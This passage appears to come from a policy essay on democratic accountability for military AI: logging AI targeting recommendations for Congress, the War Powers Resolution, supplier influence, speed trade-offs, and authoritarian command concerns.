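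Congress needs records to hold those in command of military AI to account. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends human accountability for AI that advises commanders, along with purchasing standards that require such systems to be reliable and possible to monitor. Congress could refuse to fund a targeting system unless it recorded what the AI recommended, which warnings it gave, and who approved the strike. Legislators with security clearances could inspect those records soon after a strike, and the public could see them later.

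Older laws on war were written for slower fighting than AI allows. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, a campaign could hit 2,000 targets before the notice was due. The president might also argue that the law didn't apply. In 2011 the Obama administration said the 60-day limit didn't cover American operations in Libya, partly because American troops faced so little danger. A president with an automated force could make the same argument about many more wars. Security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried about this kind of "riskless warfare", which makes fighting politically easier.

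Suppliers are a useful source of warnings but a poor substitute for law. They can act sooner than legislators because they know what their systems can do and sometimes how the armed forces use them. Their employees can object too. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. But suppliers also want contracts, and a government can often replace one that refuses. Following the advice to use several independent suppliers protects against a secret loyalty in one company's model, but it also makes it easier for the government to do without any one company.

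### Whether democracies lose speed

The Pentagon's January strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If rivals face no courts or hostile legislators, democratic checks could look like a military disadvantage.

Most of these checks take no time during a battle, however, because a legislature can set limits beforehand and auditors can examine records afterwards. Only a check between the decision and the action, such as a second person's consent, slows a commander. Democracies could reserve that check for decisions with the largest consequences, such as starting a war or using force at home, and leave missile defence to rules approved in advance. The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute did make it harder for the Pentagon to use a leading model, but a law that had already settled the permitted uses might have prevented much of the delay.

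GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, reached 1.5 million users in about six months, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Widespread use of an office tool is weak evidence about how AI is used in combat, but it doesn't suggest that courts and Congress have stopped the armed forces from adopting AI. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western forces may have an advantage because they have long trusted junior commanders to make decisions. Officers who have to wait for permission from the top could receive AI advice in seconds and still act slowly.

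Much less is known about authoritarian states. China's army has asked developers for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders, but a request doesn't show how much authority the software will have. The experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that authoritarian governments would use AI without democratic accountability, but these were American concerns, not evidence from inside Chinese or Russian command posts. Public oversight is easier to assess in China, where the armed forces answer to the Communist Party and no independent court or opposition party can force them to explain a decision.

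Authoritarian leaders still have to worry about whether soldiers will obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The party imprisoned him and found other officers, so his refusal didn't prevent the massacre, but a leader who remembered it would see the appeal of an army that couldn't refuse. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario describes AI advisers as having a similar appeal. But a leader with an automated force would also have to trust the engineers who maintained it, any of whom might be able to redirect it. Fear of a coup could therefore lead an authoritarian government to divide control or keep people in the chain of command, even if that slowed the force down and no voter or judge had demanded it.
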